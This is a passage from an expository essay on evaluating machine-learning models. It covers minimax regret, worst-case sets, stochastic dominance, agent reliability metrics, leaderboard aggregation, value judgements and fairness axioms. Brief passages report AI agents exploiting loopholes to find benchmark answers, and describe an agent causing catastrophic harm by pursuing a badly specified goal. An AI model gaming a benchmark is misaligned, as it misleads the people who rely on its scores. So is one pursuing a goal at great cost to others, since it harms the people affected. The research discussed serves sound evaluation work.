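Minimising the maximum loss picks X, because its maximum is 10 and Y's is 11. This choice depends only on the first population, where the models hardly differ, and ignores Y's large advantage in the second. A model's *regret* in a population is its loss minus the lowest loss available there. *Minimax regret* picks the model whose largest regret is smallest, which here is Y.

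Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951, in a review of a book by Wald. Wald had studied minimax loss for people who could not justify any particular probabilities, and Savage called minimax loss "ultrapessimistic". *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) recommends minimax regret for evaluating predictive algorithms ("OOS" means out-of-sample). A method with a small maximum regret performs close to the best available method in every population under consideration.

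Their main complaint is about ordinary testing, in which a developer trains a model on one sample and measures its accuracy on held-out data. Such a test does not show how the method would have done with a different training sample, or how the model will do on a different population. Dominitz and Manski would evaluate the method on every training sample it might receive and every population it might meet. Call a possible pair of populations, one that supplies the training data and one that the model will serve, a state s. The rule is then to choose the method c that minimises

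max over s in S of [R(c, s) − R*(s)],

where R(c, s) is the average loss of method c over the training samples that state s might produce, and R*(s) is the lowest loss that any available action would give in that state. This combines an average over samples with a worst case over populations.

Dominitz and Manski illustrate the rule with a clinician who must either monitor a patient or begin aggressive treatment. Monitoring is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient is ill. Treatment prevents the harm from the illness but has side effects, so it is worth some fixed amount between 0 and 1 whether or not the patient is ill. If the patient's risk of illness is p, monitoring has an expected value of 1 − p. If treatment is worth 0.8, monitoring is better when p is below 20%.

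The clinician does not know p and estimates it from past patients. If p is 25% and a poor estimate leads to monitoring, the patient loses 0.05 in expected value. If p is 60%, the patient loses 0.4 from the same mistake. The expected regret is this loss multiplied by the probability that the sample leads to the mistake. A 40% chance of the mistake when p is 25% therefore gives the same expected regret, 0.02, as a 5% chance when p is 60%. Ordinary accuracy scores don't account for this difference in loss.

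Minimax loss is a very bad rule in this example. Under it, a clinician who initially can't rule out a risk above 20% must treat every patient, regardless of the data. Treatment guarantees 0.8, while any plan that sometimes recommends monitoring is worth less than 0.8 if the true risk is high. The clinician would therefore treat aggressively even after a thousand similar patients had shown an illness rate of 1%. Minimax regret also accounts for the value lost to unnecessary treatment, so the data can change the clinician's decision.

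Minimax regret has its own weakness, because adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose a third model, Z, loses 0 in the first population and 20 in the second. The largest regrets become 10 for X, 11 for Y and 19 for Z, so X now ranks above Y. Defenders can reply that Z is relevant because it shows how much better a model could have done in the first population. This reply is somewhat convincing when one buyer faces a fixed list of options, but not for a public leaderboard, where a developer could reverse the order of two rivals by entering a poor model.

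Minimax regret is also hard to compute. An analyst can often approximate one method's maximum regret by choosing a grid of possible states and simulating many training samples in each. Finding the method with the smallest maximum regret among all possible methods is much harder, and Dominitz and Manski know of no general procedure. They judge the approach currently intractable for models such as one that predicts heart-artery blockages from more than 16,000 facts about each patient. For now, their case supports minimax regret as an ideal and as a practical tool for small problems.

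### Which possibilities belong in the set

The worst case is often useless when taken over everything that could happen. If a temperature can be arbitrarily far from its forecast, every forecaster has an infinite worst-case squared error, so the measure can't be used to compare them. Sometimes models can still be compared by their largest regret. If populations are numbered s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and one model has loss s in population s while another has loss s + 1, both have infinite worst-case losses, but their largest regrets are 0 and 1.

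When the loss is capped, the worst case can fail to distinguish between models. With right-or-wrong scoring, for example, a single error gives a model the highest possible loss of 1, so all imperfect models tie. Practical worst-case measures therefore average within groups or populations, or limit the changes an attacker can make to each input.

Such limits can change the choice between X and Y. If the first population is impossible, only the second remains, where X loses 8 and Y loses 1, so the choice under minimax loss switches from X to Y. If there is instead a third population, in which X loses 10 and Y loses 30, the choice under minimax regret switches from Y to X. Adding populations can also make the worst case worse but never better, so a developer who considers more possibilities may report a worse figure for the same model.

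The limits on input changes work in the same way. An attacker who may alter every pixel by any amount can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and no classifier can be expected to keep answering "cat". If the allowed changes are too small, a model can pass the test and still fail against a real attacker.

Dominitz and Manski say that the set of populations should depend on the application. One restriction they discuss limits how much a risk can differ between similar people. For example, a clinician might be confident that 60-year-olds and 61-year-olds differ in their risk of a disease by no more than two percentage points. The clinician can then use records of one group to learn about the other, and can exclude populations that break the limit. Other researchers start with a single model of the world and add every model within some distance of it. Dominitz and Manski object that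 these researchers often don't say whether the enlarged set contains every possibility they take seriously.

The choice of set plays the same role as α in a tail average, and evidence can narrow it in the same way. Records from other hospitals show how much patients vary, and past attacks show what attackers can change. But this evidence cannot show that the set is complete, and a worst-case guarantee does not cover a population that nobody thought to include.

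### Measuring catastrophe from a baseline

The worst possible outcome is also a poor reference point for deciding what counts as a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that only a capable agent with malicious aims would bring it about. They are concerned with an AI agent that does great harm as a by-product of pursuing a badly specified goal, much as people harm animals when they clear a rainforest. Clearing the forest can be very bad for the animals, but deliberately torturing them would be worse.

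They measure performance by its value to the agent's designer, so higher numbers are better. The *baseline value*, V₀, is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Falling below it is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The *orthogonal value*, V₁, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Formally, its probability distribution is the one with the shortest description in a programming language. Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

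V ≤ ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₀.

At η = 0.5, the agent has destroyed at least half of the difference between the baseline and a world unrelated to what the designer wants.

Suppose the baseline is 10, the orthogonal value 0 and the worst possible value −1,000. An agent that lowers the value to 1 has gone 90% of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value, but less than 1% of the way to the worst. A scale that ends at the worst possible value would make the loss of nearly everything the designer had look trivial.

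Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid world. The designer wants to be near one randomly placed square and away from another. Events unrelated to these preferences are worth 0 on average. The baseline is worth about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from a starting position that past human effort has improved and 3.7 from expected further improvement. Any performance of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

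Their other example is a designer who has spent a long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or empty it completely, but it cannot describe a city, so the orthogonal value corresponds to losing the city. This is still much better than the worst case, which a short program cannot describe either. For a designer with a phobia of spiders, the worst case might be a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. The argument is informal and depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description, though Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological.

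An earlier paper of theirs, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), placed the threshold for catastrophe between two values. The higher was the best an agent could do with no information about the world or the designer's wishes, which they compare to a robot that falls over and lies there. The lower was what a highly capable agent would achieve while pursuing a goal unrelated to those wishes. They now consider this second kind of definition problematic, because it is not obvious what such an agent would achieve.

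The new definition still treats V as an expected value, which a defender of the worst case would reject. Suppose an agent in the grid world has a 99% chance of achieving a value of 9 and a 1% chance of achieving 0. Its expected value is 8.91, above the baseline of 7.8, so its performance is not catastrophic for any η, even though it achieves 0 in one deployment in a hundred. To count that outcome as a catastrophe, an evaluator would have to apply the threshold to each run separately and then decide how many catastrophic runs to accept.

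## The case for reporting several measures

If an agent scores 9 in most runs and 0 in one run out of a hundred, describing its performance takes at least two numbers, such as its expected score and its share of catastrophic runs. Many evaluators conclude from cases like this that no single number should represent a model's performance. They recommend publishing several measures and letting readers weigh them.

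### When one number is enough

Reporting several measures is unnecessary if every sensible measure ranks two models the same way. One model has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if, when each model's losses are sorted from smallest to largest, its loss is lower at some positions in the list and higher at none. Equivalently, none of its quantiles is higher and at least one is lower.

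The mean, the quantiles, the tail average and the worst case can then never favour the dominated model, because none of them improves when a loss rises. Some other measures can, such as the mean plus twice the standard deviation, which penalises variability. Suppose one model has a loss of 1 on every case, and another has a loss of 0 on half the cases and 1 on the rest. The second model is never worse, but this measure favours the first, which scores 1 while the second scores 1.5. Worst-group loss can also favour a dominated model, because it depends on which groups bear the losses.

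*Second-order stochastic dominance* is a weaker condition, requiring only that one model's tail average be no higher than another's for any α and lower for some. Suppose Model M has a loss of 1 on every case. Its tail average is 1 for every α, while Model A's is 1 when α = 1 and higher for every smaller α. M therefore dominates A in this sense, although A has the lower median. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* that anyone who maximises expected utility and is averse to risk will find the dominant option at least as good.

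Neither condition ranks any two of Models A, B and C, so choosing among them requires a judgement about which losses matter most. Nitsure and colleagues compare such models by how far each falls short of dominance. In the first-order version, they square the gap between the two sorted lists at each place and find what share of the total comes from places where a given model is worse. A beats B by 2 on 90 cases and loses to it by 8 on 10, so the squared gaps total 360 and 640. A's share is 64% and B's is 36%, which puts B ahead. Without squaring, the totals would be 180 and 80 and A would be ahead, so the method still involves a choice about how much large losses count.

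Nitsure and colleagues combined eight automatic metrics into one score for each answer and compared language models on 5,000 prompts. Flan-T5 ranked close to last on both kinds of dominance but sixth on mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model scores higher than the others. Win rates ignore how much lower a model scores when it loses, so they can hide very bad answers. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the test to several metrics at once, so that it also accounts for whether a model tends to do badly on them together.

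### What researchers report

Readers can check for dominance only if they have the whole loss distribution, and research papers rarely provide it. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021, half on language and half on computer vision. Of these, 195 evaluated a model.

| What the paper reported | Papers out of 195 |
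|---|---|
| Accuracy or error rate | 76 |
| F-score or a similar overlap measure | 74 |
| Test data from the same source as the training data | 175 |
| Test data from a different source | 53 |
| Statistical significance | 31 |
| Any margin of error | 26 |

Few papers broke their results down by group, and none analysed fairness. Most of the common metrics also treat different kinds of error alike.

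Hutchinson and colleagues point out that these habits suit research that compares learning algorithms, but not decisions about whether to use a particular model. By most metrics, a vision system that misses a pedestrian on the pavement makes the same error as one that misses a pedestrian crossing the road. An evaluator who keeps the scores but not the images cannot tell these failures apart.

A later audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), also found gaps in the papers behind eight agent benchmarks and four older tests. None of the eight agent benchmark papers reported what the agents cost to run, and only three of the 12 papers gave full counts of failures by type. Twelve papers are too few to show a trend, and such audits depend on judgement. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, reviewers agreed only 71% of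 the time on a yes-or-no question about subscores, where guessing would give 50%.

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short document that accompanies a model and states what it is for, how its developers tested it, and how well it did for different groups of people and combinations of groups. The combinations matter because a breakdown by one trait at a time can hide a problem. Suppose a model fails for 5% of young men and older women but 25% of young women and older men, and the four groups are of equal size. Its failure rate is then 15% for men, women, the young and the old.

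Group results also let readers calculate an average for their own population. If a diagnostic model fails 10% of patients under 60 and 20% of older patients, a hospital where 70% of patients are older can expect a failure rate of 17%, provided that its patients in each age group resemble those in the test. The hospital could not calculate this from the developer's overall average alone.

### Twelve measures of reliability

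A failure rate, even for a single group, counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database equally. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where engineers assess the frequency and severity of failures separately. It measures agents with 12 metrics in four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the metrics record |
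|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats and tool interfaces change, and when the instructions are in other words |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and how far it is from the outcomes on average |
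| Safety | The share of tasks without a rule violation, and the severity of the violations that occur |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors. They ran each agent five times on every task under the same conditions, and did further runs to test robustness.

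The metric for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three out of five. This design keeps higher accuracy from automatically raising the score, but it also makes the score misleading on its own. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while an agent that succeeds on 71.1% scores 0.71.

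Accuracy in the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third on reliability. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The size of the lag is uncertain. *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) described the February draft, which covered 14 models and found that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on GAIA, the general benchmark, and one-seventh as fast on the customer service benchmark. This is hard to reconcile with the final paper, which shows slower progress on GAIA than on the customer service benchmark. In between, the researchers added newer models, closed loopholes that let agents find GAIA's answers, and corrected the formula for consistent outcomes, which had given 0 to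 every task with mixed results.

Accuracy and reliability are also on different scales. Many robustness scores are already close to 1 and cannot rise much, so a gain of a few hundredths in overall reliability is not necessarily slow progress. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight-line projection would bring agents to full reliability in three years, but they doubt it because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

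The individual metrics are more useful than the overall score for finding out what to fix. Recent models state confidence closer to their success rate than older models did, but on GAIA their confidence does not predict noticeably better which tasks they will fail. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence matches its success rate perfectly but gives no warning of any particular failure. Most agents also handle tool failures well, while some become much less accurate when a user rephrases a request.

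Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall score as the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because good scores elsewhere could hide rare but severe harm. Their combined safety score can also hide such harm, because it equals 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations. An agent that commits a violation of the greatest severity, 1, on one task in a hundred scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits minor violations, of severity 0.25, on four tasks in a hundred. Only the separate figures for frequency and severity distinguish the two agents.

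Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own metrics because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. Sceptics think a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, which would make these metrics redundant. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for an agent that never fails. They believe accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before unattended, high-stakes work could do without separate measures of reliability.

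### From many rankings to one

People who read several measures often still want a single ranking. One method compares models two at a time and ranks the one that wins on more metrics higher. *Beyond Arrow* shows how this can fail, using three language models' results on the formal logic questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The results come from the version of MMLU in HELM, Stanford University's collection of language model tests.

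| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
| Second | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 seconds) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
| Third | GPT-3.5 (40%) | GPT-4 (0.49 seconds) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model we rank first, another beats it on two of the three metrics.

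Averaging each model's ranks avoids such cycles, but adding a model can change the order of two others, as it can with minimax regret. On high school world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moves Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 is less accurate than all 15, but it is faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it moves only Claude 3 Opus down a place in the ranking by time.

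In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule of this kind avoids every such problem. Suppose there are at least three models and two metrics, and the rule uses only the order in which each metric places the models. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions for every possible combination of orders:

- The result is a ranking without cycles.
- If every metric places one model above another, so does the result.
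- The order of two models in the result depends only on how the metrics order those two.
- No single metric always determines the result.

The difficulty comes mainly from the third condition, which requires the rule to compare each pair of models separately. The results of these comparisons may be inconsistent with one another, as the formal logic example shows.

Averaging the scores avoids the theorem, because scores contain more information than a ranking. But which model has the higher average then depends on how spread out the scores are on each task. Suppose model P scores 90% and 60% on two tasks with yes-or-no answers, and model Q scores 70% and 75%. P has the higher average, 75% against 72.5%. If coin tosses replace half of the answer key for the first task, the expected scores on it fall to 70% for P and 60% for Q. P is still better on the first task and Q on the second, but Q now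 has the higher average, 67.5% against 65%.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that irrelevant changes like these can substantially reorder real leaderboards. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and 11 that combine rankings. The more the model rankings differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more its final ranking could change. Combining varied tasks to get a fuller picture therefore makes the overall ranking less stable.

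Arrow's theorem covers every conceivable combination of rankings, however, and real metrics follow patterns. *Beyond Arrow* gives three conditions under which pairwise majorities always produce a consistent ranking:

- **Single-peaked rankings.** We can arrange the models along a line, for example by size, so that each metric has a best point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. The number of metrics must be odd.
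- **Group-separable rankings.** We can split any set of three or more models into two blocks so that each metric places one whole block above the other. The number of metrics must again be odd.
- **Near-agreement.** Any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The researchers tested these conditions on HELM's MMLU results, using 3,486 combinations of 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one condition held in all 57 subjects. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent ranking, which pairwise majorities gave in 93.65% of the individual comparisons, against 66.64% for random rankings. Cycles are still easy to find by searching, with at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects.

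Rankings were most often consistent when the metrics measured nearly the same thing, so that the extra metrics added little information. The ranking was consistent every time with three versions of accuracy, and in 80.84% of cases with one accuracy metric plus time and length.

The ranking may also be poor because pairwise majorities ignore the size of each difference. In the formal logic example, GPT-3.5's advantage of 0.17 bytes over GPT-4 counts as much as GPT-4's advantage of 25 percentage points in accuracy.

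When no consistent ranking exists, *Beyond Arrow* recommends checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, an evaluator can publish a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from the public collection OpenML, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had an overall winner. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

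A shortlist can also serve people with different tastes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) criticises rankings that give each model one quality score regardless of who uses it. If people try only the top three models, a large group with shared preferences may find none that suits them. The paper proposes using methods from voting theory that give such groups fair representation.

### Turning a profile into a decision

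A hospital that receives 12 scores for each of two models still has to choose which one to buy. If its managers weigh the scores by instinct, nobody can check how much each score counted. A formula for combining them would at least make the weights public. This is a strong objection to publishing several scores without guidance on how to use them.

Buyers can use thresholds to choose between models when the measures disagree. Suppose a buyer requires a mean loss of at most 1.5 over all cases and at most 6 over the worst 10%. Model A exceeds the limit for the worst cases and Model B exceeds the limit for all cases, so only Model C passes, although it is not the best on either measure. If several models pass, the buyer can choose the one with the lowest mean loss over all cases. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a trial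 environment, with stricter requirements where no person reviews its work. They also warn that developers can game the metrics, and that passing should be necessary for release but not sufficient.

The right profile depends on how the system will be used. A brainstorming tool should not give the same ideas every time, so its buyer may leave consistency out of the profile. But a developer could also use this flexibility to leave out an unflattering result.

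The more measures there are, the easier it is to find a flattering one. A's developers could truthfully call their model the best by citing the mean, B's by citing the worst case, and C's by citing the 95% quantile. Having more measures can also make it more likely that a model looks better by chance. Suppose two models are equally good on 12 independent metrics, and on each metric the first has a 5% chance of appearing clearly better. The probability that it appears clearly better on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

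Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing the metrics before they see any results. Rabanser and colleagues did so to keep their expectation of slow progress from influencing the choice. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to justify every metric by more than its earlier use by others. It also asks them to repeat experiments and describe the distribution of results. If the full set of metrics is too large to be practical, *Metritocracy* (2025) offers ways to select a smaller representative set, so that a model that ranks highly on many of the original metrics still ranks highly on some of the selected ones.

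Setting limits in advance works only if the buyer keeps to them. If the limit on the average of the worst 10% were 4.5 instead of 6, Model C would also fail and no model would pass. The buyer should decide beforehand whether to buy nothing in that case. Otherwise they will be tempted to relax whichever limit their favourite model missed.

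## Whether the choice is a value judgement, and who should make it

The buyer's limits on the mean and the worst 10% left only Model C. A colleague who has read the same test results may set those limits at 2 and 4, which leave only Model B. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether a loss of 40 would put their firm out of business, or about values, such as how much harm to a few people a benefit to many can justify.

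### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot keep values out of their work. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxin than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

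Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Pathologists examining the same slides of rat livers from a study of the pollutant dioxin disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes a false alarm about dioxin more likely, while counting them as healthy makes regulators more likely to miss a real danger.

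Suppose a model screens patients for cancer, and a missed cancer is m times as bad as a false alarm. If a patient has cancer with probability p, the expected loss is p × m for clearing the patient and 1 − p for flagging them. Flagging is better when p is above 1/(1 + m). If m is 9, the model should flag everyone with a risk above 10%. A developer who never thinks about m and flags patients whose risk is above 50% has in effect set m to 1.

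Someone who approves or rejects a whole model can also be wrong in two ways. They can approve a model that badly harms a few people, which is more likely if they judge by the mean, or reject a model that would help almost everyone, which is more likely if they judge by the tail average. In Holland and Tanabe's formulation, P{C(h) ∈ D} ≥ 1 − δ, Rudner's argument applies most directly to δ, the accepted chance of an unacceptable model. The choice of C involves values in a more basic way, because C determines what counts as an unacceptable model.

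### Reporting facts and leaving values to users

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that to report a probability of 90% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Gregor Betz has since defended a version of Jeffrey's view in which scientists hedge each claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. A developer who followed this advice would publish the loss distribution with its margins of error, without making a recommendation.

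Readers of a report that listed every loss could calculate the mean, any quantile and any tail average themselves, so the developer would not have to choose among them. But the losses would still reflect someone's view of how bad each error is. Publishing the raw errors would help, but someone also decided what counts as an error. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a system that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted healthcare spending as a stand-in for need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system underestimated how much care Black patients needed. A full list of its errors in predicting spending would not have revealed this.

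Users can also choose only among models that somebody has built. If a developer trains only for a low average and produces Model A, even a perfect report on A is little use to a buyer who would have preferred Model B. The user is also often not the person who bears the losses. For example, a hospital reads the report and buys the model, but its patients go undiagnosed when the model misses a disease.

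The design of a study can favour averages before there are any results. A randomised trial compares the average outcome of people who received a treatment with that of people who did not. Suppose one treatment gives every patient an extra year of healthy life, while another gives half of them three extra years and takes a year from the other half. Both raise the average by a year. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so the trial does not directly show which patients the treatment harmed. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi argued in 2019 that when researchers rely mainly on such trials, policy makers who care about equality or the worst-off struggle to find the evidence they need.

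Evaluators of learned models can often run two models on the same case and see who would lose from a switch. They can't see this reliably if they keep only the averages or test on too few kinds of people. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, warn that two evaluations can have the same expected harm but distribute it very differently. They also cite a review of 130 medical AI devices with US approval, 93 of which had not been assessed at more than one site. A test in one hospital can't show differences between hospitals, whichever summary measure the evaluator chooses.

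If values are unavoidable, people need a way to tell proper influences from improper ones. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* compares several proposals. One view, common among engineers, is that any value may shape a system as long as performance does not suffer, but this doesn't help in choosing a measure, because the measure defines what counts as performance. Douglas more usefully proposes that values may determine how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. An evaluator may therefore demand more testing of a model that could kill someone, but may not understate its failure rate because the model would do good. Elizabeth Anderson's test is that values must not drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion, which a developer fails by picking the measure after seeing which one favours its model.

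### What evidence can settle

| Evidence can show | It cannot show |
|---|---|
| How often each kind of error occurs and what follows from it | How many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer |
| Who bears the losses, and whether the same people bear them every time | Whether a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another |
| Whether anyone can reverse a loss or compensate for it | How much risk of an irreversible loss is acceptable |
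| How often the system runs, and whether its errors come together | Whether many small losses can outweigh one severe loss |

The facts in the left column resolve many disputes that look like disputes about values. If two managers agree that their firm must survive, and one opposes Model C for fear that a loss of 40 would bankrupt the firm, they can check the accounts. If the firm runs the model a million times a year and could easily absorb such a loss, the long-run argument applies and the mean is a sensible choice for both managers.

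Other disputes remain even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose Model D fails nobody in one group and 40% of an equally large second group, while Model F fails 30% of each. We could score each model by giving a weight of w to the failure rate of its worse-off group and 1 − w to its overall failure rate, so that lower scores are better. D then scores 20 + 20w and F scores 30, so F is better if w is above one half. Testing can measure the failure rates precisely, but it cannot determine what w should be.

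The choice of w is a value judgement in the sense that data alone cannot settle it, but this does not make every choice equally good. People can still give better and worse reasons for a particular w. They can object, for example, that it leads to choices its supporters would reject, or that it depends on who happens to be asking.

### Axioms move the disagreement

Axioms seem to offer a way to derive the right weight instead of choosing one. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, start with the average loss in each group and ask what properties a rule for combining these averages should have. Five of their seven axioms make up coherence, the standard from finance. The other two are these:

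- **Aversity.** Unless every group has the same average loss, the measure is higher than the mean.
- **Law invariance.** The measure depends on how large the groups' losses are and how much each group counts, but not on which group has which loss.

The aversity axiom rules out the plain average. Williamson and Menon consider it essential because it penalises any departure from equal losses. Someone who agrees with Harsanyi that equal concern for everyone leads to the average will therefore reject aversity. The independence axiom instead rules out tail averages.

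People who accept all seven axioms may still disagree about D and F. Williamson and Menon's main example of a suitable measure is the tail average across groups. For F, it is 30% at any α, because F's groups do equally well. For D, it is 40% when α is one half or less, and 20%/α above that. F therefore does better at α = 0.5, D does better at α = 0.9, where it scores about 22%, and they tie at α = 2/3. As α falls from 1 towards 0, the tail average moves from Harsanyi's average to Rawls's concern for the worst-off, so choosing α means taking a position in their old dispute.

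Law invariance also raises moral questions. Model E fails 40% of the first group and nobody in the second, so if the groups count equally, law invariance requires a tie between D and E. Someone who thinks society owes more to the second group because of past discrimination will reject that tie. Williamson and Menon allow the groups to have different weights, so someone has to choose them. If the second group makes up only 10% of users, D's mean failure rate is 4% when groups count in proportion to their size and 20% when they count equally. Williamson and Menon associate equal weights with Harsanyi, but a chooser with an equal chance of being any *person* would weight the groups by size.

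Williamson and Menon tested the tail average on census data, with men and women as the two groups and 100 random splits into training and test data. Putting more weight on the worse-off group reduced both the gap between the sexes and the accuracy. A developer can learn from such results how much accuracy is lost by reducing the gap, but not whether the loss is acceptable. Williamson and Menon do not claim that their axioms identify the only legitimate measures. They accept that there may be a case for the mean plus the standard deviation of the groups' losses, which falls outside their definition.

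Other sets of axioms lead to other families:

- *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing* (2022) derives measures of inequality in two versions. In the absolute version, adding the same amount to everyone's result leaves inequality unchanged, so failure rates of 10% and 20% are as unequal as 30% and 40%. In the relative version, multiplying everyone's result by the same number leaves it unchanged, so 10% and 20% are as unequal as 20% and 40%.
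- *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) adds a new axiom to familiar ones to characterise the family that generalises the tail average through a penalty function. It also examines how much total risk rises when two institutions toss a coin to decide which of them takes which loss.
- Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, take their measures from the economics of social welfare and justify them by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position.

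The axioms are still useful because people can argue more easily about whether equal treatment of groups should ignore history than about whether α should be 0.5 or 0.9. Once they answer, the proofs show what they are committed to.

### What people choose behind a veil

Harsanyi and Rawls reached opposite conclusions about what people would choose without knowing their own position. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer put the question to groups of five students in experiments described in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Each group discussed four principles for distributing income: the highest average, the highest minimum, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom. The group had to agree on one before its members knew which income class they would be in. A random draw then assigned them to classes, and the experimenters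 paid them accordingly.

More than three-quarters of the groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose Rawls's principle of making the minimum as high as possible. For learned models, the equivalent is to pick the model with the lowest average loss among those whose worst-group loss is below a limit. The result depends on the limit. With a limit of 35% on the failure rate in any group, this rule picks F, and with a limit of 45% it picks D. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups also had to decide how high the minimum should be.

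More recently, *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reported five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Players in a small group gathered wood from separate fields, some thick with trees and some nearly bare. Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. It could raise the group's total by working mostly in the rich fields, or it could give priority to the worst-off players. Some participants knew which field they would have when they chose, and others did not.

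Participants who did not know their position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did, and were more likely to endorse a principle of doing so on reflection. Weidinger and colleagues attribute the difference to thoughts about fairness rather than to political views or attitudes to risk. If that is right, people behind a veil are doing more than gambling on their own prospects, which is all Harsanyi's chooser does. The results held whether participants read a description of the game or played it.

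The two experiments offered different options, which may explain why one found little support for Rawls's principle while the other found that ignorance makes people favour the worst-off. Most groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment chose a compromise, a high total with a guaranteed minimum. Participants in the AI study had to pick one of two principles, so they could not choose that compromise.

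Choices like these are evidence about which rules people would accept when they can't favour themselves. They count against the claims that everyone naturally wants the best average or that everyone wants the best worst case. They also suggest a procedure in which a panel sets a limit on worst-group loss before anyone knows which group the model will serve badly.

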